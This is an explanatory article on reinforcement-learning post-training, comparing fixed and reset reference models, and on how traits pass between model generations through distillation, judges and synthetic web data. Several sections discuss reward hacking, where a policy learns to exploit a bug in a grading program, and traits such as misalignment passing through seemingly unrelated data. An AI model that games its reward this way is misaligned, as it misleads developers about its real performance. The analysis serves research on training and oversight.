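*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, and it describes a version of the algorithm with resets built in. The developers keep the policy in training, a snapshot of it that writes the current batch of responses, and the reference. The snapshot changes with every batch, but the reference changes only at the start of each iteration. One iteration has five steps:

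1. Copy the current policy into the reference.
2. Sample a batch of questions and draw a group of responses to each (64 in the main experiment).
3. Score the responses with a reward model. Subtract the group's average score from each one and divide by the group's standard deviation to get its advantage.
4. Update the policy to make responses with positive advantages more likely, with a penalty for diverging from the reference (β was 0.04 in the main experiment).
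5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of batches. Then train the reward model further on the policy's recent responses, mixed with 10% older data.

The reward model's training labels come from checking the answers, so each iteration adds new information about which responses are right, which resetting the reference alone does not do.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy. Training a reasoning model can take thousands of steps, during which the policy may diverge far from its first reference. The developers did this to balance stability and exploration.

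### ProRL, run by run

NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning method, ProRL, includes resets. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems that a program could score. The researchers tracked the model's performance on separate validation problems and did a "hard reset" when scores fell or stopped improving. A hard reset replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and clears the optimizer's state, which is the running statistics of past gradients that the optimizer uses to set the size of each update.

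| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First run, on math, code, science and logic puzzles | Scores rose, then fell as training became unstable |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | Responses suddenly grew longer, because the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Responses shortened a little, then progress levelled off |
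| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets, and 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | Scores and response length rose |
| 8 | Longer context window, and 16 responses per prompt again | Slight gains on hard math, larger ones elsewhere |

The final model scored an average of 14.7% higher than the starting model on math, 13.9% higher on coding and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model had consistently put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

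Liu and colleagues say resets were necessary because the KL term can come to dominate the loss and leave the policy almost unable to change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the same explanation for why training with a fixed reference tends to stall after a few hundred steps. But β was only 0.0001 in this experiment, so even a divergence of 1,000 nats would add only 0.1 to the loss. The penalty did have some effect, since a comparison run without it lost variety faster. A few tokens with extreme probability ratios can also make the estimated divergence spike. Liu and colleagues always cleared the optimizer when they reset the reference, and they often changed other settings too, so the experiment shows that hard resets can revive a stalled run, but not how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

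The first reference in this experiment was already far from a model of human text, because it was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose own reference had changed during training.

### Fixed, averaged and missing references

Preference training almost always uses a fixed reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) contrasts this with the original form of PPO (which GRPO simplifies), which typically used the previous version of the policy as the reference. Resetting the reference is therefore partly a return to older practice, with longer intervals between updates.

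Some methods move the reference gradually. WARP penalizes the policy for diverging from a running average of its own weights. TR-DPO, a variant of DPO, shifts the reference part of the way towards the policy as training proceeds, or replaces it at fixed intervals. If, in the ideal tilting case, the reference takes on a tenth of the policy's additional tilt in each round, the accumulated exponent grows by a tenth of r/β per round, so ten partial updates add as much as one full reset. Averaging slows the drift but doesn't cap it. The earlier 90% blend had a cap only because each round mixed the original model back in.

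Elastic Reset resets the policy instead of the reference. At intervals, it replaces the policy's weights with their running average and restarts that average from the initial model. Each reset undoes some of the recent training, including some of the drift.

Other developers leave out the KL term. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five reinforcement learning runs with no KL penalty and no reward for variety. Each run trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. The algorithm limits how heavily it counts samples whose probability has changed since the policy generated them. Like the limits used for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, this limit doesn't restrict the total change in the policy. Training only a small number of weights doesn't put a definite limit on how far the model's outputs can move either.

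### How training can lose the best responses

A fixed reference seems the cautious choice, but it can make learning extremely slow. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse this problem using a quantity called response coverage:

C(π) = E_x[ 1 / π(Y*_x | x) ]

Here Y*_x is the set of responses to prompt x that earn the highest reward. If a policy gives one of these responses with probability 0.2, it takes five draws on average to see one. Coverage averages this number of draws over prompts, so a lower value is better. A policy that needs two draws for one prompt and 100 for another has a coverage of 51.

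A base model with good coverage can already produce the best responses, and best-of-n sampling would find them quickly, but the model can lose them during training. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, the simple algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. In its most basic form, it adjusts the model's score for each response in proportion to the response's current probability times how far its reward is above or below average. The score of a common, fairly good response can therefore rise faster than that of a rarer, better one.

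For example, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, and a second response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%. The other 20% is spread thinly over many responses with a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.74. The best response's score rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052, while the second's rises at 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. Since the probabilities must add up to one, some of the second response's gain comes from the best response's probability. The average reward rises throughout, but the best response's probability falls to about 10% before it starts to rise.

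Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can be far worse. For any small ε, they construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, but REINFORCE must pass through a policy with a coverage of exp(c/√ε), where c is a constant, before it can settle within ε of the highest reward. If c were 1, the probability of the best response would fall to about 1 in 22,000 at ε = 0.01 and roughly 1 in 10^43 at ε = 0.0001.

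The paper calls this coverage collapse. The average reward rises during the collapse and then plateaus for a long time, because responses the policy almost never gives contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The proof assumes exact gradients, so the collapse isn't a result of sampling too few responses.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the best response from becoming exponentially rare. For the policy to finish within ε of the highest reward, the penalty's coefficient β can be no larger than about ε. A penalty that weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has become that rare. Training without a penalty has the same result.

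The theorem concerns a problem designed to cause coverage collapse, so it doesn't establish how often collapse happens in real training runs. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to occur in practice because the problem is so simple, but they illustrate it only with a simulation of a similar artificial problem.

### How resets still reach the optimum

With resets, β can stay large. Each round aims at the policy that results from tilting the current one by exp(r/β). A large β keeps this target close to the current policy, which makes it relatively easy to learn. The result then becomes the next reference. If every round were exact, the average reward after t rounds would fall short of the maximum by at most

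β · ln C(π_0) / t

where π_0 is the base model. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 1 and the base model has a coverage of 6. Since ln 6 is 1.79, 18 rounds are enough to bring the average reward within 0.1 of the maximum. A base model with a coverage of 1,000 would need only 70. The best responses never lose probability along the way, because tilting multiplies them by the largest factor.

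Real rounds aren't exact, and their errors can compound, so the main positive theorem specifies how accurate each round must be. With a coverage of 6, β = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.1, it requires 25 rounds, each ending within about a millionth of a nat of its ideal policy. On at least three-quarters of prompts, every policy in the series then gives the best responses at least half as often as the base model did.

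This standard is demanding. Huang and colleagues point out that practical methods commonly take only one to four gradient steps between updates of the policy that generates the responses. Their full results on how much training is needed assume a simplified model, in which training adjusts weights on top of fixed features and the reward is a linear function of those features. The theory treats a whole response as a single action and leaves out tasks with many rounds of interaction, such as those AI agents carry out.

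The reference can also be reset without an explicit KL penalty. The method used for Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 takes the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the latest reference assign to a response, and trains the policy so that this value matches the response's reward relative to the average. Huang and colleagues show that this method also ties each update to the current policy, and they prove a similar guarantee for it.

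### If the reward is a flawed proxy

In this theory, the best response is the one with the highest reward. If the reward is a proxy, the guarantee applies to whichever response scores highest on it, including one that exploits a fault in the proxy.

Suppose that one response in a million exploits a bug in the program that grades answers and earns a reward of 1, while every other response is an honest attempt that earns 0.9. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^0.1, or about 1.1. The exploit stays at about 1.1 in a million, however long training continues. If the reference is reset after every round, each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. The exploit would account for about half of all responses after 138 rounds and 99.8% after 200.

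The same numbers would describe a success if the rare response were instead a correct proof that every other attempt had missed. Resets are efficient because no fixed model keeps the policy from reaching the highest reward. For the same reason, the objective sets no final limit on how far training can move the policy toward that reward, though developers can still stop early.

Coverage collapse might even help when the reward is flawed, because a run that settles on common, decent responses may never discover a rare exploit. An algorithm that preserves rare high-scoring responses will preserve exploits too. Huang and colleagues don't consider this case.

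However, Ackermann and colleagues showed in their summarization experiment that a fixed reference isn't always safer in practice. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change, such as different formatting, greatly raises the score. Runs with resets ended in flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's weights hardly affect the proxy reward, and the reward model was more accurate there.

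They then tried to favour flat regions directly by replacing the KL term with a penalty on the size of the gradient. This worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments. In one experiment, a small model solved school math problems and another model graded its answers. Without the new penalty, the gradient grew just as true accuracy collapsed. Penalizing the gradient's size prevented the collapse.

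Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out errors that are themselves flat. A reward model that consistently scores longer answers higher could have an error of this kind, since a slightly different answer of the same length would score about the same. The policy could then drift towards longer answers for many rounds without reaching a sharp peak.

### The case for keeping the base reference

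*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the opposite advice, to keep the base reference fixed, for runs in which the reward climbs while performance on a separate test falls.

Verma also proposes an automatic monitor that stops the run or rolls it back if the KL divergence spikes and performance on the separate test declines. Liu and colleagues respond to similar signs by resetting the reference. If the reward is sound but the optimizer has become unstable, a hard reset can get training going again. If the policy has begun to exploit the reward, stopping or rolling back is the better response, because a reset would make the damaged policy the new reference. Someone has to read the high-reward responses to tell which problem has occurred, since the divergence and the test score aren't enough to tell them apart.

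Neither side has fully tested whether to reset the reference. Verma's experiments ran on one or a few processors. NVIDIA's run used about 16,000 GPU-hours, but it had no matching run that cleared the optimizer and kept the original reference.

A fixed reference may also restrain the policy less than β suggests. DeepSeekMath adds an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the training loss, as do Liu and colleagues. Verma warns that this estimate gives the right divergence on average but the wrong gradient. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.001 under the reference to 0.9 under the policy, the exact gradient of the KL divergence pushes back with a weight of β × ln 900, or 6.8β. With the usual estimate, the weight is β × (1 − 0.001/0.9), or just under β, and it can never exceed β however much the token's probability has grown. Verma recommends subtracting the penalty from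 the reward instead, which avoids the problem.

The quality of the fixed reference model also matters. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* warns that a strong penalty for moving away from a weak reference can pull an image model back to poor outputs. It therefore uses a better-performing version of the pretrained model as the fixed reference.

### What developers of open models do

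Developers of open models have not settled on one practice.

| Practice | Examples | Does the training objective limit total divergence from the starting model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Most preference training | Yes, to a degree that depends on β |
| Moving reference | DeepSeekMath's iterative GRPO, DeepSeek-R1, ProRL, Kimi K1.5, Kimi K2 | No |
| No KL term | Olmo 3, GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K3, the five Nemotron 3.5 Super runs | No |

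The choice depends partly on the reward. Fixed references remain common where developers train on human preferences. Resetting the reference or omitting the KL term is common in long reinforcement learning runs on reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer. Such a program can have bugs, but a confident tone doesn't affect the score it gives. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the KL penalty is riskier when a reward model or another language model supplies the score.

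Developers who reset the reference can still keep a copy of the starting model and measure the policy's divergence from it on a sample of prompts. This takes little compute, because the starting model only has to assign probabilities to responses the policy has already written. The measurement would track the policy's total distance from the starting model, which the penalty no longer reflects after a reset, but it wouldn't limit that distance.

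## How traits pass from one model to the next

Developers can measure how far one training run has moved a policy by comparing it with a saved copy of the starting model, but this comparison doesn't reveal which traits the starting model had already inherited. Developers can pass a trait to a new model by fine-tuning it on a predecessor's outputs, training it to match the predecessor's probabilities, using the predecessor to score its responses, or starting training from the predecessor's weights.

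### What each route carries

Training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities transmits far more information than fine-tuning it on the teacher's outputs, which are only text that developers can read and filter first. Suppose the teacher completes the sentence "My favourite animal is the" with "dog" 60% of the time and "owl" 30% of the time. A sampled sentence contains only one completion, but the probabilities give the student both figures, along with one for every other token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. "Owl" can therefore affect training even if it never appears in the text that developers filter.

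A judge can pass on its preferences, even for styles it doesn't use itself, because the student writes its own responses and training reinforces those the judge scores highly. Under exponential tilting with β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward for a style multiplies the odds of that style by about 2.7 in a single round.

A model that starts from its predecessor's weights inherits everything at once, including behaviour nobody has tested, and keeps whatever later training leaves unchanged.

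### The DeepSeek-R1 chain

The Chinese company DeepSeek used several of these routes in developing its reasoning model R1 and related models. The first model was R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

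For R1, the developers collected a few thousand examples of reasoning in a more conversational style, some of them cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero. They fine-tuned a model on these, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote candidate answers, and the developers combined the best of these with data for writing and other general tasks to make a new fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. A last stage of reinforcement learning added rewards from learned preference models.

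DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on that set. These distilled models learned from text that R1's rewards had shaped, though they had no reinforcement learning of their own. NVIDIA started its ProRL runs from the smallest of them, adding its own optimization to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's general chat model, V3, also learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model.

The developers had noticed that R1-Zero mixed languages, so they could select against this while they built R1. The same steps would not have stopped a tendency they hadn't noticed from passing to R1.

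The 2026 chain from DeepSeek-V4's specialists to K2-Horizon combined two routes: matching probabilities within DeepSeek-V4, then fine-tuning on outputs for K2-Horizon.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best public account of a habit spreading across model generations comes from OpenAI. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for a check on those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

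GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

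OpenAI describes how such a habit can then reinforce itself. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers reuse some of those responses as fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

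Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

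The case is good evidence that a habit can outlast the feature that encouraged it, because developers start training the next model before they have understood the last one. It also shows why a KL limit can miss such a habit. If one response in 1,000 had mentioned goblins at first, a 175% increase would add only about 0.001 nats of divergence.

OpenAI did not establish how the habit reached GPT-5.5. It doesn't say outright that earlier models wrote the examples in the fine-tuning data, or how many examples there were. The same faulty reward may have acted again during GPT-5.5's training, or the model may have started from weights that already favoured goblins. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one possible cause removed and everything else unchanged, and it reports no such experiment.

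### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering out creature words helps only if the trait is visible in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data* that a student can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment of Cloud and colleagues. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction saying that it loves a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the teacher's original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without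 the instruction, then asked both students for their favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on code and written reasoning, and transmitted misalignment as well as harmless preferences.

The reproduction confirmed the effect in the Qwen model, although a few animals became less popular. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. The student of a Trump-loving teacher named Trump in about 78% of its responses, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The data gave little sign of the trait, and a classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's did barely better than chance. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

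Traits can also pass through ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model learned from faithful paraphrases of other texts, written by a teacher model with a preference for dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about models that share their initial weights. In a simplified version, the teacher acquires the trait through a small change Δ to its weights. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If a student with the original weights takes one small step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs,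 its own weights change by

η · JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

η · ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even though the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step towards the trait, a small enough step by the student can't take it away from the trait. The theorem doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect, and it doesn't cover students with different initial weights.

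Most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to transfer traits between different models failed, which suggested that shared initial weights might be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using variants of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did.

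| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared initial weights are therefore not necessary, but transfer is far weaker without them. Results for capabilities are similar. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The largest gain was 32.5 percentage points when teacher and student had the same base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

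To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept the same frequencies but were otherwise unrelated to the prompt or to each other. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, so the signal lay largely in how often the teacher used each number. In a larger model, OLMo, only 5% to 36% survived.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small added set. In their experiments with Qwen, the effect was strongest when the added set was moderately sized, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves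 in 50.4% of responses under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia by training all the weights, so LoRA isn't essential in every model.

In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote its own continuations of ordinary text, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. This passed on the preference in fewer training steps than training on numbers did. A few hundred distinct texts, each reused several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear between copies of the same model. Developers who merge models this way, as DeepSeek did for V4, should therefore test the teachers as well as the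 training text.

### Fading and growing over generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the number experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and started a chain from each. Every later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The first teachers mentioned owls in every response to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and to 21.1% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 responses. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because more of their number lists passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

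Without the default system prompt, tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. But their internal activations were shifted in the direction that separated the owl-loving teachers from the original model. When Vo and colleagues added a tenth-generation model's own shift to the original model, the original began to mention owls even without the system prompt. A behavioural test in one setting can therefore miss an inherited trait.

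A trait doesn't always fade when each generation learns from text that openly displays it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied seven traits, including flattery, misalignment and a mystical tone. When every round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Training on model-written documents strengthened a trait in only 12 of 270 trials. When fine-tuning strengthened a trait, the writing generally became less coherent, and in one case it turned into strings of lucky emojis.

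When Roe and colleagues repeatedly applied DPO to the latest weights, by contrast, traits such as superstitious optimism reliably grew from round to round, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Each round trained the model to prefer the latest model's responses to the initial model's, with the latest checkpoint as the reference. When they restarted from the initial model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one configuration where it remained, it stopped after the second round.

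This is consistent with how repeated selection works. Copying a teacher's outputs exactly keeps a trait at its current strength, while applying a preference for the trait to the latest model strengthens it in every round. Mentions of goblins may therefore have increased mainly because a reward favoured them, with the reuse of outputs carrying the habit forward, but OpenAI's account isn't enough to confirm this.

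### When a judge scores its own students

An earlier model that writes a student model's training data may later judge the student too. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges tend to favour students trained on the judges' own outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against one another.

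The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds the average of its win rates with both teachers as judges. If its own teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the rival teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the student's score is 20%. The final score is the average of the two students' scores. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with students based on Mistral-7B and 27.9% with larger students based on Qwen. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so the bias doesn't appear with every pair of teachers.

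The bias persisted into a second generation. When a student of the judge wrote the training data for a new student, the score was 19.3%, or 22.3% if the new data used different prompts. The score was 8.9% when the judge was from the same series as the model that wrote the data, such as GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4o wrote the data. Training on a teacher's choices also passed on less of the bias than training on its text. The score was 5.2% with DPO on pairs the teacher had ranked.

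The judges could not reliably recognize their students' writing, but a small classifier identified which student had written a response 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to account for much of the bias in that pair.

This score compares judges only with each other, so it doesn't measure which of them is closer to human opinion. It does show a risk in using one model both to write training data and to test the successor trained on it. The successor may score well partly because it resembles the judge, and developers could mistake that resemblance for improvement.

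### Distillation between companies

Models also inherit traits from other companies' models, though much of what is publicly known about this comes from accusations. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI sent a memo to a US congressional committee in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek was distilling leading US models to train the next version of R1. OpenAI also said DeepSeek was using new methods to get around its defences.

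Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It also alleged that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

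Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would provide text for fine-tuning. It also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against rubrics, which would make Claude a reward model. If so, the grading could have passed some of Claude's preferences to DeepSeek's models without any of Claude's text in their training data.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies use too. Anthropic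 agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but it objects to competitors distilling a company's models without permission.

Outsiders can't easily check these allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but it has a commercial interest in the dispute. Outsiders also can't tell from the number of exchanges how many became training examples or how much they changed the resulting models. Even the smallest figure could matter, though, since 1,000 examples can be enough for fine-tuning. If a developer keeps a teacher model secret, anyone tracing where a model's habits came from won't know which earlier models to examine.

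## Synthetic data in the training of later models

In distillation, a developer chooses a teacher model. But a model can also learn from earlier models without anyone planning it, because people publish machine-written text on the web and developers collect web pages for pretraining.

### How much of the text is still human

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for pretraining. AI detectors make mistakes, so they estimated the error rates from labelled texts and from pages archived before 2022, when nearly everything a detector flagged was a false alarm. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by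 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .edu domains | 6.1% |
| .gov domains | 5.8% |
| Most central domains in the web's link network | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |

These figures count pages rather than words, and a page that someone polished with a chatbot counts the same as one that a chatbot wrote. They also describe the archive before developers filter it. A developer who favours well-linked sites or uses older snapshots will get a higher proportion of human-written text.

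Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. For example, the Allen Institute put thinking traces into Olmo 3's mid-training data. The web estimate doesn't include such additions, so it doesn't measure the synthetic share of any particular model's training data.

The effect of synthetic data on a later model depends largely on whether anyone selected the text before training. A model trained on its predecessor's unselected output tends to lose rare content. Training only on outputs that people liked also optimizes the model for whatever they liked.

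### Copying without selection

In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Shumailov and colleagues studied chains of models in which each model trains only on the output of the one before. They called the resulting damage model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarizes the three errors they blamed for it: a finite training set misses some rare content, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

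The first error alone can cause losses. Suppose a dialect word appears in 1% of documents, and each model trains on 100 documents from its predecessor and reproduces their proportions exactly. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the first 100 documents all lack the word, in which case no later model can produce it. The chance that the word has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and about 84% after ten.

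The word still appears in 1% of documents on average across many such chains, because it has become about six times as common in the few chains where it survives. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that such averages are a poor guide, since developers care about the outcome of a single chain of models. It defines collapse by what becomes almost certain to happen in one chain.

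This process neither favours nor disfavours the word, so its frequency drifts at random. Shumailov and colleagues found similar drift in a simpler model, which repeatedly fits a normal distribution to numbers drawn from the previous fit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the variance in this model shrinks to zero, but the error grows without limit because the mean drifts away from its true value.

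Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared chains of models in which each generation's data replaced the previous generation's with chains in which all the data accumulated. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, error on real data kept growing when data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

In the dialect example, suppose each model adds 100 documents to a pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool. After ten batches, only the first tenth of the pool is human-written. But each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so it shifts the word's frequency less. The variance of that frequency is by then about 1.5 times that of a single sample of 100 documents, and it can never exceed 1.64 times, however many generations follow. If each batch instead replaces the last, the variance after ten batches is 9.6 times that of a single sample.

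### The dispute over model collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some papers count any rise in error on real data as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Other definitions concern lost variety, lost rare content, or new content that the real data would never contain.

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau in the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

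Researchers also disagree about how much mixing in real data helps. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that the damage generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, find that error can stay bounded even as the real share shrinks towards zero, provided the real data remain in the pool. Much of the disagreement again comes from definitions, since a bounded error can still be higher than the error from real data alone.

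Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear that future models will be useless is exaggerated, because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote the accumulation study, so they are defending their own result. The group still expects some rare content to disappear and says it is unclear how much. They also note that developers may more realistically train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, in which case error seems to stabilize, though no theory yet explains why.

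They argue that in a resampling chain like the one in the dialect example, the expected number of generations before only one kind of output remains is proportional to the size of the training set times the entropy of the original distribution. They estimate that for a corpus as large as the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of this total collapse.

That does little to protect rare content. If data are replaced each time, a phrase's chance of disappearing depends on how many times it is expected to appear in the training set, not on the size of the set. A phrase expected once in a training set of a quadrillion tokens is about as likely to disappear as the dialect word expected once in a set of 100 documents.

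### What iterated learning adds

Researchers who study how languages evolve use similar chains, which they call iterated learning. Each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's speech, and the learners' own expectations can gradually replace what the first speaker said.

Suppose a verb has a regular and an irregular past tense, and speakers use their preferred form 90% of the time. Each learner starts out 70% confident that the previous speaker prefers the regular form, hears one example, updates by Bayes' rule, and adopts each form as their own preference with the resulting probability. If the first speaker prefers the irregular form, the chance that a later speaker prefers the regular one is 28% after one generation, 45% after two and 65% after five. This chance approaches 70%, the learners' initial confidence in the regular form, whichever form the first speaker preferred.

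The ten-generation owl experiment was a chain of this kind, and the preference for owls faded towards the original model's own habits.

Shumailov and colleagues ran another chain with OPT-125M, a small language model. They fine-tuned the first model on Wikipedia text and each later model on its predecessor's output. Error on real text rose at first, then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Later models tended to produce text to which the first model assigned high probability, which fits the idea of a pull towards the learner's habits. But they also produced some text that the first model never would have, so accumulating errors must have contributed too.

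A company may give its next model a new architecture and new pretraining data, so successive models will not necessarily tend towards the same habits.

### When people choose what the next model copies

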